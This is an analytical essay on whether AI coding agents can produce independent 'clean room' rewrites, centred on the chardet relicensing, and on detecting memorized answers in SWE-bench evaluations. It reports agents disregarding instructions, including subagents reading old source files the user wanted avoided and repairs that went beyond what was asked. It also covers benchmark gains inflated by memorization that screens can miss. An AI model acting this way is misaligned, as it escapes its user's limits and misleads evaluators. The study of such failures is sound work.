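Pilgrim objected two days later. *Can coding agents relicense open source through a "clean room" implementation* (Willison, 2026) quotes both sides. Pilgrim wrote that the maintainers had no right to change the licence, and that their claim of a complete rewrite was irrelevant because "they had ample exposure to the originally licensed code".

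Blanchard agreed that he knew the old code well and that this had not been a clean room. But he argued that a clean room is only a way to ensure the new code is independent, and that he could show its independence by measurement. JPlag measured a maximum similarity of 1.29% between version 7.0.0 and the release before it, while other pairs of releases mostly scored between 80% and 93%. He also wrote that he had started in an empty repository with no access to the old source, and had told Claude not to base anything on LGPL code.

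Corbet (2026) points out in *The relicensing of chardet* that if a model translated chardet into Lisp, the similarity would be quite low, but most people would still say the new code derived from the old.

Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the LGPL's third version, saw no basis for requiring the LGPL, because nobody had identified protected expression from earlier versions of chardet in the new one. His argument concerns what the new code contains, not whether Claude wrote it independently. The JPlag score helps to answer that second question only if rewrites based on the old code would usually score higher. The licence change still stood in October, when *chardet 7.7.0* (2026) was available under 0BSD, an even more permissive licence that had replaced MIT in March.

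### What the 1.29% measures

JPlag's usual score, the average, compares the matching tokens with the combined length of both programs. The maximum compares them with the length of the shorter program alone, so the two scores can differ greatly.

In Blanchard's later table of results, for example, versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 have an average similarity of 3.3% and a maximum of 80%. Version 6.0.0 added a huge amount of generated language data, which lowered the average, but it kept the old detection code. Blanchard calls version 6.0.0 "still a derivative".

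Between 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 the table gives an average of 0.04% and a maximum of 1.30%, based on three matches with 47 tokens in total. These figures imply that version 7.0.0 has about 3,600 tokens and the two versions together about 235,000. If every token of the new version had come from the old one, the average would still have been only

$$\frac{2 \times 3{,}600}{235{,}000} \approx 3\%$$

The average is therefore useless here, and Blanchard was right to cite the maximum in his reply. He is also right that the three matches are not evidence of copying. One is a block of import statements, one sets up command-line options, and one pairs a list of language codes with unrelated variables.

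### Sixty-nine rewrites with the original at hand

Moumoula and colleagues, at the University of Luxembourg, tested how a rewrite scores when the agent definitely had the original. They took no position on chardet. They chose six popular copyleft Python projects, each with fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and had agents rewrite them as follows:

1. An operator opened a copy of the project and pasted in a fixed prompt asking for a rewrite.
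2. In a new conversation, the agent ran five or six tests that compared the rewrite's output with the original's, and repaired the rewrite until it passed or the session ended.
3. The researchers archived the result and scored it with JPlag.

The operator never edited the code and sent only fixed prompts and the word "Continue". For rewrites with a new file layout, the operator used another fixed prompt to ask the agent to delete the files it had replaced.

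Five models each rewrote the same face-swapping program under three prompts, producing the first 15 rewrites. All 15 passed the tests, and the initial rewrite took a median of 18 minutes. A prompt that asked for new names in the same file layout gave a median average similarity of 64%. A prompt that also asked for a different programming style gave 51%, and one that asked for a new architecture from the ground up gave 22%. Renaming everything did not hide the copying from JPlag in a rewrite by Qwen 3.7 Plus, which scored 99.5% under the first prompt.

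The other 54 rewrites all used the ground-up prompt. Three models each rewrote the six projects three times. Of these rewrites, 42 scored below 25%, and 34 of those also passed the tests. Six scored below 5%. So an agent given the whole original can still produce a working program with a low score.

These scores are averages, unlike chardet's 1.29%. Using maximum scores instead, 35 of the 54 were below 25%. The tests ran only 20% to 58% of the lines in each original, so a rewrite that passed them could still be wrong in behavior they didn't cover.

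### The same setup, different scores

The scores varied greatly even within one project. Each row below covers nine rewrites, and a setup is one model working on one project.

| Project | Median | Lowest | Highest | Setups with runs on both sides of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-Live-Cam (swaps faces in video) | 9.1% | 1.8% | 29.4% | 1 of 3 |
| algo (sets up a private network) | 6.8% | 2.2% | 48.2% | 1 of 3 |
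| agenticSeek (runs an AI agent locally) | 14.0% | 5.7% | 28.3% | 1 of 3 |
| ChatTTS (generates speech) | 16.5% | 9.1% | 36.7% | 1 of 3 |
| PDFMathTranslate (translates papers) | 11.1% | 4.8% | 19.0% | 0 of 3 |
| heretic (removes refusals from language models) | 26.0% | 5.5% | 80.4% | 3 of 3 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote algo three times from the same prompt, and the rewrites scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. In 7 of the 18 setups, identical runs fell on both sides of the 25% threshold. With a threshold of 15%, this happened in 12 setups, and with a threshold of 30%, it happened in 5.

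Moumoula and colleagues divided the variance of the 54 scores among its sources. Differences between repeated runs of the same setup accounted for 61%, the project for 14%, the model for 0.1%, and combinations of project and model for 25%. With only three runs of each setup, some of the 39% not due to repetition comes from chance differences between setups. If neither the project nor the model had any effect, repetition would account for 36/53, or 68%, of the variance on average. The observed 61% is not far from that, and the researchers found no detectable effect of either one.

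Some of the variation came from agents disregarding their instructions. Files from the original sometimes remained after the clean-up, and the agents sometimes restructured a program when they were supposed to make only small repairs. Eighteen rewrites crossed the 25% threshold during repair. But repetition still accounted for 54% of the variance in the scores from before repair.

Because the scores vary so much, someone can run an agent several times and publish the lowest-scoring version. In each of the 18 setups, the lowest of three scores was 17.2% or less. Six of the 54 runs scored below 5%. If every run independently had that chance, ten runs would produce at least one such score about 69% of the time. The median run took around 50 minutes, including repair. Anyone who offers a low score as evidence should say how many versions they generated and how they chose the one they published.

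### Imports and other distinctive facts

JPlag often missed the connection between an original and its rewrite, so the researchers looked for features that might survive rewriting. They listed the outside libraries each original imports and compiled a fingerprint of 97 to 172 facts per project, including those imports, unusual strings and numbers, and configuration values. They then measured how much of each list reappeared in the rewrites.

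At first, this seemed to work. Rewrites kept 54% of the original's imports and 48% of its fingerprint, while unrelated projects shared only 10% and 13%. Of the 42 rewrites with low JPlag scores, 93% still kept more of the fingerprint than any unrelated project contained.

But a face-swapping program needs libraries for handling images and running neural networks, whoever writes it. To measure how much of the code the task determined, one of the researchers wrote a same-task control for each project from a description of its capabilities and the tests. The controls also contained 54% of the original's imports. On a larger set of distinctive facts, the controls matched 50% and the rewrites 45%.

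The researchers then checked whether either measure distinguished the 54 rewrites from the six controls. The AUC was 0.45 for imports and 0.40 for the larger set of facts, where 0.5 is chance. A randomly chosen rewrite usually shared fewer distinctive facts with the original than a randomly chosen control did. One possible reason is that the agents had instructions to rearrange everything, while the author of the controls followed the field's usual conventions.

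Most of the 35-point difference in fingerprints came from the task, but it would have looked like strong evidence of copying to an auditor who had compared the rewrites only with unrelated projects. Filtration prevents this error in court, but a detector tested only against unrelated code will always make it.

### How independent were the controls?

The controls are the weakest part of the experiment, as Moumoula and colleagues acknowledge. Each project has only one, and the same person wrote all six. That person had read the originals, although another passage in the paper describes the controls as written without contact with the original code. A strict same-task control requires an author who has never seen the original.

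The same author also extended the controls after seeing the first results, because the early versions were much smaller than the rewrites. For the face-swapping program, this raised the share of distinctive facts found in the control from 33% to 44%. On average, the rewrites had more of these facts than the early control but fewer than the extended one.

Knowing the originals could have led the author to include more of their details, which would hide a real difference between copying and independent work. The researchers accepted a control only if its JPlag similarity to the original was 0%, which may have had the opposite effect by pushing the author away from natural choices. The AUC of 0.40 is also very uncertain because there were only six controls, and its 95% interval runs from 0.15 to 0.67.

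For algo, by contrast, the rewrites contained 49% of the distinctive facts, while the control contained only 18%. The control left out the part of the program that configures remote servers, but the rewrites still contained more of the facts when the researchers compared only a module that both versions covered. The experiment therefore gives good reason to distrust comparisons with unrelated code, but it doesn't show that a rewrite removes every trace of copying.

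It also has no runs in which an agent worked from a specification without the source. The nearest published evidence is *ProgramBench*, whose agents had only the finished program and its documentation. No model passed every test for any program. In attempts that passed at least 75% of the tests, four of the models typically wrote 10% to 29% as many functions as the original programs had. But the agents could use any programming language, and the benchmark did not score their code with JPlag.

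Blanchard made this kind of comparison by hand for chardet. He found that encoding detectors from Firefox, Google and IBM all take the same general approach. They look for telltale opening bytes, rule out impossible encodings and score the rest statistically. IBM's detector is not fully independent, because it drew on the same Mozilla research as chardet. The comparison still makes it unreasonable to treat the general approach as a sign of copying, but it can't show where the smaller details came from.

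### Why high and low scores are not equally informative

The Luxembourg figures show roughly how little a low score changes the odds. Ground-up rewrites made with access to the original scored below 25% in 78% of cases. If independent programs always score below 25%, a low score is 1/0.78, or about 1.3, times as likely for an independent program as for a rewrite. If the two explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, a low score raises the probability of independence from 50% to 56%.

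A high score can change the odds much more. If 1% of independent programs scored above 25%, compared with 22% of the rewrites, a score that high would be 22 times as likely with copying as without it. The 1% is hypothetical, because the controls had to score zero and so can't be used to estimate the real rate. A rate of 1% is plausible for programs with thousands of lines, but not for short functions.

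chardet's score was far below 25%, and that deserves some weight. Moumoula and colleagues note that two rewrites of *different* projects scored up to 10.5% against each other, and that 22 of the 54 scored no higher than that against their own originals. They place chardet's 1.29% in this range, where JPlag can't distinguish a rewrite from unrelated code. But none of the 54 scored as low as chardet did. The lowest was 1.8%, so with 95% confidence fewer than about 6% of such rewrites would score 1.3% or less.

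A score below 1.3% may not be good evidence of independence, because independent programs may usually score higher. The median score between rewrites of different projects was 3.0%. Those six projects may also not be comparable to chardet, because most of them connect existing machine-learning libraries, while chardet's value is in its own algorithms. Nobody has measured how often an independent encoding detector would score below 1.3% against the old chardet.

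The same problem arises when evaluators check benchmark answers for copying. *RecreationWorld* (2026), a benchmark in which agents recreate existing software, compared the agents' code with the original source line by line. After removing boilerplate, the median overlap was below 0.1% on Ubuntu, macOS and Windows, and the highest was 3.2%. This makes large-scale verbatim copying unlikely. The paper acknowledges that the check would miss memorized code that had been renamed or restructured. A line-by-line comparison is even easier to evade than JPlag.

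### What the transcripts added

Blanchard later published the transcripts of his sessions with Claude and a log of every time Claude had accessed the old code. The log shows more contact than his first reply to Pilgrim suggested. At Blanchard's request, Claude had read several files from the old project, most of which he had written himself. Willison had already noticed one of these files in the published plan for the rewrite.

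The log also records access that Blanchard had not requested. On February 27, subagents (helper agents started by the main one) read all of `universaldetector.py`, the 567-line file that coordinates the old detection process, while working on compatibility with version 6.0.0. Blanchard calls this "exactly the kind of exposure I was trying to avoid". He also points out that he had committed the new detection engine two days earlier, and that none of the old files containing the core detection methods appear in the log.

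The JPlag score was the same before and after these disclosures. The transcripts show what the agent read and when, which no comparison of the finished programs could have revealed.

They can also help explain particular matches. Another similarity tool found that the old and new versions both contained a table of equivalent encodings, which pairs `euc-kr` with `CP949`, for example. Blanchard argues that any encoding library would need these facts, so the table looks like a convergent solution. But according to the log, the subagents took the entries of a table of encoding names from `universaldetector.py`. If this is the same table, Claude had seen the old entries, even though a programmer could have worked them out independently.

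For these reasons, Moumoula and colleagues conclude that evidence about the process is worth more than evidence about the output. An auditor would want the prompts, the complete logs and a record of every file in the workspace. A clean room that uses an agent would also need technical barriers around the old code, because Blanchard's instruction not to look at it did not keep the subagents out.

Records can be incomplete, because the person whose independence is in question usually holds them and could leave out a session. They are also hard to interpret. When *ProgramBench* gave agents internet access, it had nine AI judges check each transcript for cheating, such as looking up the source code. For the three stronger models, the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks.

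Someone who wants to hide copying is unlikely to publish a transcript. In Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026), the developers of a version of Linux for Apple computers complain that others took their unfinished code and used language models to rewrite it and "obfuscate its origin". Their MIT licence allowed this kind of rewriting, so they moved the project to the GPL.

### What a clean room cannot remove

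Even a perfect record of the workspace does not show what the model learned in training. Blanchard asked Claude to describe chardet's internal design without searching the web or running commands. The result, *chardet architecture regurgitation*, explains how the library divides detection among specialised components and traces individual bytes through several of them.

Blanchard found that the model's description left out some components, got a formula wrong and used made-up names for three states that are only numbers in the real code. He takes these errors as evidence that the model can't reliably reconstruct the source. That inference is reasonable but limited, because he asked for a description of the design, and a prompt containing the opening lines of a file might have produced more of the actual code.

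Some details in Claude's description from memory were correct. It included the minimum confidence threshold of 0.20, which the subagents also took from `universaldetector.py`. Blocking access to the file would not have kept that value out of the new version.

In a traditional clean room, a company can hire programmers who have never seen the original, as NEC did for its microcode. The equivalent for a model would be to train it without chardet or any near copy of it. chardet has been public for twenty years, and its code has presumably spread to many other projects, so only a developer with control over the training data could attempt this. Anyone else who claims to have run a clean room with an agent can document what was in the workspace, but has to admit that the model may have been trained on the original.

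## Can the model recite the benchmark?

Outsiders can't search a closed model's training data, but they can test what the model has memorized. An auditor gives the model part of a benchmark task and checks its output for correct details that the prompt did not contain. If those details are specific enough, they were almost certainly in the training data.

How much a recitation matters depends on which part of the task the model recites. An agent working on a SWE-bench task sees the issue (the original bug report or feature request) and the old code, but not the gold patch or the hidden tests. A model that recites the issue or the old code has seen material the agent would get anyway. Reciting the patch or the tests is more serious because they contain the answer.

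### How OpenAI questioned the models

In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the ID, description, gold patch and tests, then had 15 turns to get matching details out of the target model. It could change the target's instructions, try different questions, or write the first words of the target's answer.

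After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new task-specific information had appeared and graded the contamination from "none" to "strong". GPT-5, the auditor, already had the answer and could easily reveal it, so another judge checked the strong cases for leaks. OpenAI staff then reviewed the examples chosen for publication.

Each model got fifteen turns on each of 500 tasks, or 7,500 attempts. With that many attempts, a model could produce a few short patches by luck, but not a long, distinctive passage. OpenAI did not publish the number of strong cases, so the audit shows that each model had seen some of the tasks, but not how many. SWE-bench Pro is the nearest thing to a control. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases there, and no model produced a complete gold patch word for word. OpenAI switched to reporting Pro, while Anthropic kept reporting Verified after screening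 out problems that showed signs of memorization, according to *SWE Atlas* (2026).

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used human experts to count how often four models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v4-Flash, showed signs of having seen a task before. Each model started with the task's ID and a small part of the issue. The experts revealed the rest piece by piece and checked the model's answers for correct details they had not yet revealed. Every model showed clear signs of exposure on more than 65% of tasks, and recalled part of the patch or tests on more than 18%. The weaker signs were file names, function names and the general logic of the fix. A model can infer some of those once it has read enough of the issue, so the 18% figure is the better guide to how often a model remembers the answer.

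### Three recitations compared with their issues

OpenAI published one strong example from each model. They differ a great deal in what they show about exposure to the solution.

**Astropy.** Claude Opus 4.5 recited a comment and the four lines of code beneath it. The gold patch deletes this passage, although OpenAI describes it as the change that the fix introduced. The issue also quotes the whole passage, as Lightrun's copy, *Consider removing auto-transform of structured column into NdarrayMixin*, shows, so an agent would have it in its prompt before opening any files.

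The issue proposed warning users first and deleting the code in a later version. The gold patch simply deletes it, so a model that said this unprompted would have shown some knowledge of the fix. But GPT-5 had already described the task in its question as stopping the automatic conversion that this code performs. Opus added only that the fix "removed/changed" the code, which is almost no evidence that it had seen the solution.

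**The login function.** From a task ID and a one-line hint, GPT-5.2 produced what OpenAI calls the exact gold patch for Django's login function. The two new lines do match exactly, but GPT-5.2 put them in a different place. This is the start of the function after the real fix:

```python
def authenticate(self, request, username=None, password=None, **kwargs):
    if username is None:
        username = kwargs.get(UserModel.USERNAME_FIELD)
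    if username is None or password is None:
        return
```

And this is GPT-5.2's version:

```python
def authenticate(self, request, username=None, password=None, **kwargs):
    if username is None or password is None:
        return
    UserModel = get_user_model()
    if username is None:
        username = kwargs.get(UserModel.USERNAME_FIELD)
```

Some Django sites identify users by email address. Their login code can pass `email` instead of `username`, and the function then looks up the address in `kwargs`. GPT-5.2's version returns before that lookup, so those users couldn't log in. GPT-5.2 did label its patch approximate.

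The misplaced lines could come from an imperfect memory of the patch, or from a good memory of the old function and a guess at the fix. The main evidence that GPT-5.2 remembered the patch is that it also checked the password, when the hint mentioned only the username. If a quarter of programmers who knew the function would have done that unprompted, and a model that remembered the patch always would, the likelihood ratio is 4 in favor of remembering the patch.

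The ratio also depends on the body of the issue, but OpenAI's post prints only the title. People who report bugs often suggest a fix. If this reporter suggested the same condition, GPT-5.2 could have learned it from the issue, and an agent being tested would find it in the prompt.

**The username pattern.** Gemini 3 Flash received only a task ID, for a bug in how Django checks usernames. Django compares each username with a regular expression, a pattern that describes which text is allowed. As Grosse explained in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, the old pattern ended in `$`, which in Python also accepts a line break at the end of the text. There are three patterns to compare:

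```
before the fix           ^[\w.@+-]+$
suggested in the issue   \A[\w.@+-]+\Z
gold patch and Gemini    ^[\w.@+-]+\Z
```

`\Z` matches only at the very end of the text. At the start, `^` and `\A` behave identically in this code, so either would work. According to the discussion under the issue, the programmer who fixed the bug went back to `^` after checking this. Gemini gave the pattern from the fix, not the one from the issue.

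That match is weak evidence by itself, because keeping `^` is the smallest possible edit. If half of independent solvers would keep it, the likelihood ratio is only 2. But Gemini also identified the bug from its ID alone and gave the correct line numbers for both changes, even though the issue contains no line numbers. Of the three examples, this is by far the strongest evidence that a model had seen the solution.

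Gemini reproduced the task description less accurately. GPT-5 had asked for it character for character, but Gemini paraphrased it and presented the final pattern as the reporter's suggestion. Gemini had apparently mixed up the issue with the fix, which would be hard to do without having seen both.

### Testing for exposure without asking for the patch

*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) argues against comparing a model's output with the gold patch at all. The comparison can raise a false alarm when a model infers a similar patch from the issue, and it can miss memorization when a model has memorized the fix but writes it differently. The paper instead splits the problem into two questions that are easier to answer.

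The first is whether the model trained on the project. Wu and colleagues pick snippets that recur within the project, contain a word that is rare elsewhere, and give few clues to that word. They show the model the code leading up to the word and count how often it supplies the word exactly. Suppose a model that had never seen the project would succeed 10% of the time. The chance of at least 8 successes in 20 independent attempts would then be

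$$\sum_{i=8}^{20}\binom{20}{i}\,0.1^{i}\,0.9^{20-i} \approx 0.0004$$

The researchers also check whether the fix was still in the project's code just before the model's training cutoff, which they can do because project histories are public. They compare the patch with the code from that date and, if the comparison is inconclusive, run the task's tests on that code. If the model trained on the project and the fix was there, they count the task as contaminated.

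On three open models with known training data, the method had an AUC of about 0.9. Snippets from one project resemble each other, so the attempts aren't fully independent and 0.0004 would be too low. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and remove near-duplicates to reduce the dependence.

The same reasoning makes the Astropy example more informative. The issue dates from 2022, more than three years before Claude Opus 4.5 was released. A model so familiar with the old code had probably also trained on later versions of the project, including the file with the fix. That exposure wouldn't show that Opus could recall the fix.

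### When passing the tests is evidence

OpenAI first suspected contamination because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One was the Django task whose hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`. The task is to add a way to stop users from creating new records through groups of forms for editing database records.

That feature's parameter could have had a different name. Rav (2016) proposed `can_create` in *Provide a way for model formsets to disallow new object creation*. *GSoC Task 6* (2019) describes a version that a student built for Google's Summer of Code, which used `edit_only`, so the name was public before Django adopted it. But GPT-5.2's working notes connected the name with particular Django releases, which suggests that the model had learned about the finished feature.

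When tests require something the task doesn't mention, a pass is evidence of exposure, because even a skilled independent solver would have to guess it. Suppose 10% of independent solvers would name the parameter `edit_only`, and a model that remembered the feature would do so 90% of the time. If the rest of the task is easy, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 9. But if the description had asked for an "edit-only" view, perhaps half of independent solvers would choose that name, and the ratio would fall below 2. The description may have contained such a hint, since OpenAI says only that it did not explicitly require the parameter.

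To see how common such tests are, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation. In 26, they checked for behaviour the description didn't mention. The remaining seven had other problems.

How much a pass reveals depends on what the solver had to guess:

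- A task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, asks for type hints to appear in diagrams. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. They import `get_visibility` from the same file, so the name fits the project's style and a good guesser has some chance.
- A task from SymPy, a mathematics library, describes one bug in a function, while its tests cover three. A programmer who rewrote the function carefully might fix all three without having seen the tests.
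- A task described in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* required a warning with exactly the wording that the project's developers had settled on in a later discussion. A pass on that test would be nearly conclusive evidence of exposure. OpenAI created the Verified selection partly to remove tasks like this one.

The 31 solved tasks are harder to interpret as a group. If they came from the 82 flawed tasks, an unexposed model with a 5% chance of passing each would pass about four. With a 40% chance, it would pass about 33, and 31 would be unremarkable. OpenAI did not estimate this chance, and reviewers may underestimate how well a strong model can guess a project's conventions. The note about `edit_only` is more convincing than the total because it shows the model recalling the missing detail.

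### Naming the faulty file from the issue alone

Another way to audit a model is to ask it for something less than the full patch and compare the results with those for other code. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models an issue and the project's name, without the code or a list of files, and asked which file needed changing. An answer was correct if it exactly matched the path of any file in the gold patch. The projects in Verified averaged about 760 Python files each.

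OpenAI's o3 did best on Verified. The last column leaves out issues that contain a file path or an import statement.

| Issues | Number | o3, all issues | o3, no path given |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76% | 70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 200 | 69% | 63% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same projects | 217 | 59% | 50% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 245 | 55% | 47% |

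The paper's summary gives 53% as the highest score on other projects, but its chart shows 55% for o3 and 56% for Claude Opus 4. Either way, the gap is about 20 points, which Liang and colleagues attribute to memorization of both individual tasks and the 12 projects in SWE-bench.

The gap could also arise because the issues in Verified make the file easier to infer. Removing issues that give a path hardly changes the gap, but an issue can point to a file without giving its path. For example, Grosse's report says that the username patterns are in `contrib.auth.validators`, which translates directly into `django/contrib/auth/validators.py`. A filter that looks for paths and import statements could easily miss this.

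The wording of an issue can help a search tool find the correct source file, even if the tool has no memory of the fix. In *SWE-Tester* (2026), a standard keyword search with access to the project's files ranked a correct one first about 40% of the time on a related benchmark, SWT-Bench Verified. *BLAgent* (2026) reports that two more capable tools that can read the project ranked a correct file first for 76% and 79% of tasks in SWE-bench Lite, another selection from SWE-bench. The tasks aren't the same, but o3 scored about as well, at 76%, without seeing any files, so it must have known the layout of these projects very well.

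Knowing the layout does not explain why o3 did so much worse on newer issues from the same projects. That drop accounts for 17 of the 21 points between Verified and the other projects. Memory of individual tasks would explain it, but so would clearer issues in Verified, since developers had screened them. Some newer issues may also involve files that didn't exist when o3 was trained. The 7-point difference between Verified and the other SWE-bench tasks does not settle which explanation is right, because sampling 200 tasks could produce a difference of that size by chance.

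### A sixfold gap that depends on the scoring

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, ran a similar test on two Claude models. They compared Verified with 500 issues from BeetleBox, a collection that includes projects such as Ansible and LangChain, and with two sets of 2025 issues from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding new tasks. They report that the models were six times better at finding the edited files on Verified. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

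| What the model saw | What it had to find | Verified | BeetleBox | SWE-rebench, January | SWE-rebench, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue only | Every edited file | 65% | 12% | 17% | 12% |
| Issue only | At least one | 73% | 43% | 35% | 34% |
| Issue and list of files | Every edited file | 76% | 21% | 43% | 28% |
| Issue and list of files | At least one | 84% | 69% | 87% | 74% |

The gap is largest when the model must find every edited file. By that measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did more than five times as well on Verified as on BeetleBox, but it did only 1.7 times as well when it had to find at least one. Finding every file is harder when a fix changes several, and the researchers don't report how many files the fixes in each collection change. Until someone adjusts for that, the 1.7 ratio is safer to use.

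The bottom row is the most revealing. With a list of files, the model found at least one correct file for 87% of the January issues, slightly more than for Verified, so the January issues were clear enough to identify a file. Without the list, its score fell by 52 points on the January issues and 11 on Verified. Much of the advantage on Verified apparently came from already knowing the file names in its 12 projects. This is real exposure to the projects' layout, but an agent can see that layout as soon as it starts work.

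### Reproducing the fixed code

Liang and colleagues also tested whether models remembered the code itself. They deleted the functions that the gold patch changes and gave the model the issue, the functions' names and the rest of the file. They then measured what share of the five-token runs in the model's version also occurred in the fixed function. For Claude Opus 4, the share was 35% on Verified, 18% on the newer issues from the same projects and 14% on other projects.

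Most of a repaired function is often old code, so a model could score well by reproducing a memorized copy of the function from before the fix. To check for this, the researchers also measured overlap with the faulty version. On Verified, Opus 4's output overlapped more with the fixed version than with the faulty one, by 6.2 percentage points. On the newer issues, the output of six of the eight models tested, including Opus 4, was closer to the faulty version. A model that derived the repair from the issue should have produced output closer to the fixed version in both sets. The difference is small, but it is better evidence of exposure to the fixes than any of the file-naming results.

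In a final test, the models saw only the code before each change and had to continue it. They reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in a share of Verified tasks ranging from 12% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 32% for Claude Opus 4. Some changed passages may be short enough for a model to match without having memorized them, and the researchers did not run this test on newer issues, so the share due to memory is unknown.

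Press (2026), one of SWE-bench's creators, rejects the idea that public benchmarks are invalid because models trained on the answers. Press argues that models don't memorize these benchmarks, since scores start near 0%. This is a good argument for models that existed when a benchmark first appeared, because many of the fixes were already public. It is much weaker for models trained later, after the tasks and their solutions had spread further. Low early scores also don't completely rule out memorization, because a weak agent might remember part of a fix and still fail to apply it.

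## Did the model use what it remembered?

A model that can recite a benchmark's answer has it in memory, but may still work the answer out for itself during the test. Memory inflates the score when it lets the model pass a task it would otherwise have failed.

A model can be trained on a benchmark's answers without relying on them, as CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers, shows. When Anthropic searched the training data of its model Claude Mythos Preview, it found most of CharXiv's questions along with their answers. Its researchers then changed 100 of the questions or charts so that the original answer would be wrong, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview did better on the changed questions than on the originals, and so did the Google and OpenAI models in the same test. The changed questions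 may have been slightly easier, which could hide a small benefit from memory, but a model that relied on stored answers should have done much worse on them.

Coding tasks are harder to change in this way, because a new bug needs a new reference fix and new tests. For SWE-bench, Anthropic looked for signs of memorization in the patches its models wrote.

### Anthropic's screen

Anthropic described its method in April 2026 in the system card for Mythos Preview. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks.) The screen covered SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, which has tasks in nine programming languages. Anthropic had tried to remove benchmark material from its training data but still saw signs of memorization in all three. The screen works as follows:

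1. An auditor based on Claude compares each patch with the gold patch and gives a probability, from 0 to 1, that the model had memorized the solution.
2. A simpler rule flags any patch that repeats a substantial amount of the gold patch's comments word for word.
3. If either detector flags any attempt at a problem by any of the models, Anthropic drops that problem for all of them.
4. Anthropic recalculates the scores on the remaining problems and repeats this for thresholds across the auditor's whole range.

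The auditor looks for distinctive comments and for verbatim code where other approaches were possible. It is instructed to discount overlap that any competent solver would produce. This is the same idea as filtration, but the auditor has no set of same-task controls, so it has to judge for itself what other solvers would write. A Claude model may also mistake Claude's habits for what any programmer would do.

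The auditor's output is called a probability, but nobody has shown that a model memorized 70% of the patches that score 0.7. Checking this would require patches of known origin. Anthropic calls this kind of detection "inherently approximate", so it tried many thresholds instead of relying on one.

Dropping a problem after a single flag also makes false alarms add up. Suppose three models each make five attempts at a problem, and the detectors wrongly flag 1% of innocent patches. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is

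$$1 - 0.99^{15} \approx 14\%$$

The screen removed between 8% and 15% of each benchmark at a threshold of 0.7. Attempts at the same problem tend to be similar, so false flags would probably affect fewer problems than this calculation suggests. Still, the number of problems removed is a poor estimate of how many solutions the models had memorized.

Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview's lead over the older Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points at that threshold. The last column of this table subtracts the full 3.5 points.

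| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead | Lead after filtering, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 | 9.6 |
| Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 | 20.9 |
| Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 | 6.0 |

The headline scores include every problem, since Anthropic used the filter only to check the comparison. Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead at every threshold, although the results became erratic once fewer than about 30 problems remained. Anthropic concluded that memorization does not explain the improvement. It also pointed to similar gains on internal benchmarks, which are stronger evidence because those benchmarks are not in any training data and the model could not have memorized them.

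The conclusion allows for some recall. As Anthropic loosened the filter and let flagged problems back in, the older models' scores fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about level. Anthropic says this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some of the harder problems, which the older models couldn't solve.

The effect on those problems could be large. If the lead on Verified fell by the full 3.5 points when the filter removed 15% of the problems, the lead on the removed problems was about 33 points. Recall would produce that pattern, but so would a stronger model that solved hard problems independently and wrote patches close to the gold patch.

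### A false gain that survives every threshold

In *anthropic-error*, the GitHub user kmdupr33 posted a short simulation in which a screen of this kind appears to clear a model whose entire improvement comes from memory. The older model passes about 80% of the 500 tasks. The newer model passes the same tasks and recalls the answers to about half of the rest, so it is no better at programming.

The program gives each task a random memorization score between 0.05 and 0.9. If the newer model recalls the task, the program adds between 0.1 and 0.65, capping the total at 0.9. The imaginary detector is therefore imperfect but better than chance. For each threshold, the program removes the tasks that score above it and plots the pass rates on the rest.

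The newer model's average stays between 89% and 90%, and the older model's stays at 80%, however strict the filter. Memory was responsible for the newer model's entire gain, but someone looking at the chart would conclude that it had no effect.

The detector's errors are not the main reason. Suppose the older model solves exactly 400 of 500 tasks, and the newer one solves the same 400 and recalls 50 more. Suppose also that a perfect detector identifies those 50 and nothing else. The result depends on what the evaluator does with them:

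| Treatment of the 50 recalled tasks | Newer model | Older model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 450/500 = 90% | 400/500 = 80% | 10 points |
| Drop them for the newer model only | 400/450 = 88.9% | 400/500 = 80% | 8.9 points |
| Drop them for both models | 400/450 = 88.9% | 400/450 = 88.9% | 0 |
| Count them as failures for the newer model | 400/500 = 80% | 400/500 = 80% | 0 |

In the second row, the evaluator removes 50 tasks from the newer model's total but leaves them in the older model's total, where they are all failures. Even with a better detector, the two models would have scores on different sets of tasks, and the older model's set would be harder.

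Either of the last two rules removes the false gain, but each has a drawback. Counting recalled tasks as failures lowers a model's score even when it could have worked out the fix it remembered. Dropping those tasks for both models avoids this, but the remaining tasks are no longer representative. Here they are easier for the older model, whose score rises from 80% to 88.9% without any change in its ability.

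### Which rule Anthropic used

Anthropic dropped a problem for every model if it was flagged in any model's attempt. The main text describes "removing the union of flagged problems across all models and attempts", which is the third row of the table, and the chart gives a single count of remaining problems for all the models. The chart's caption is less clear. It describes keeping problems whose score "according to any of the models" is at or below the threshold, which could mean that one low score is enough to keep a problem.

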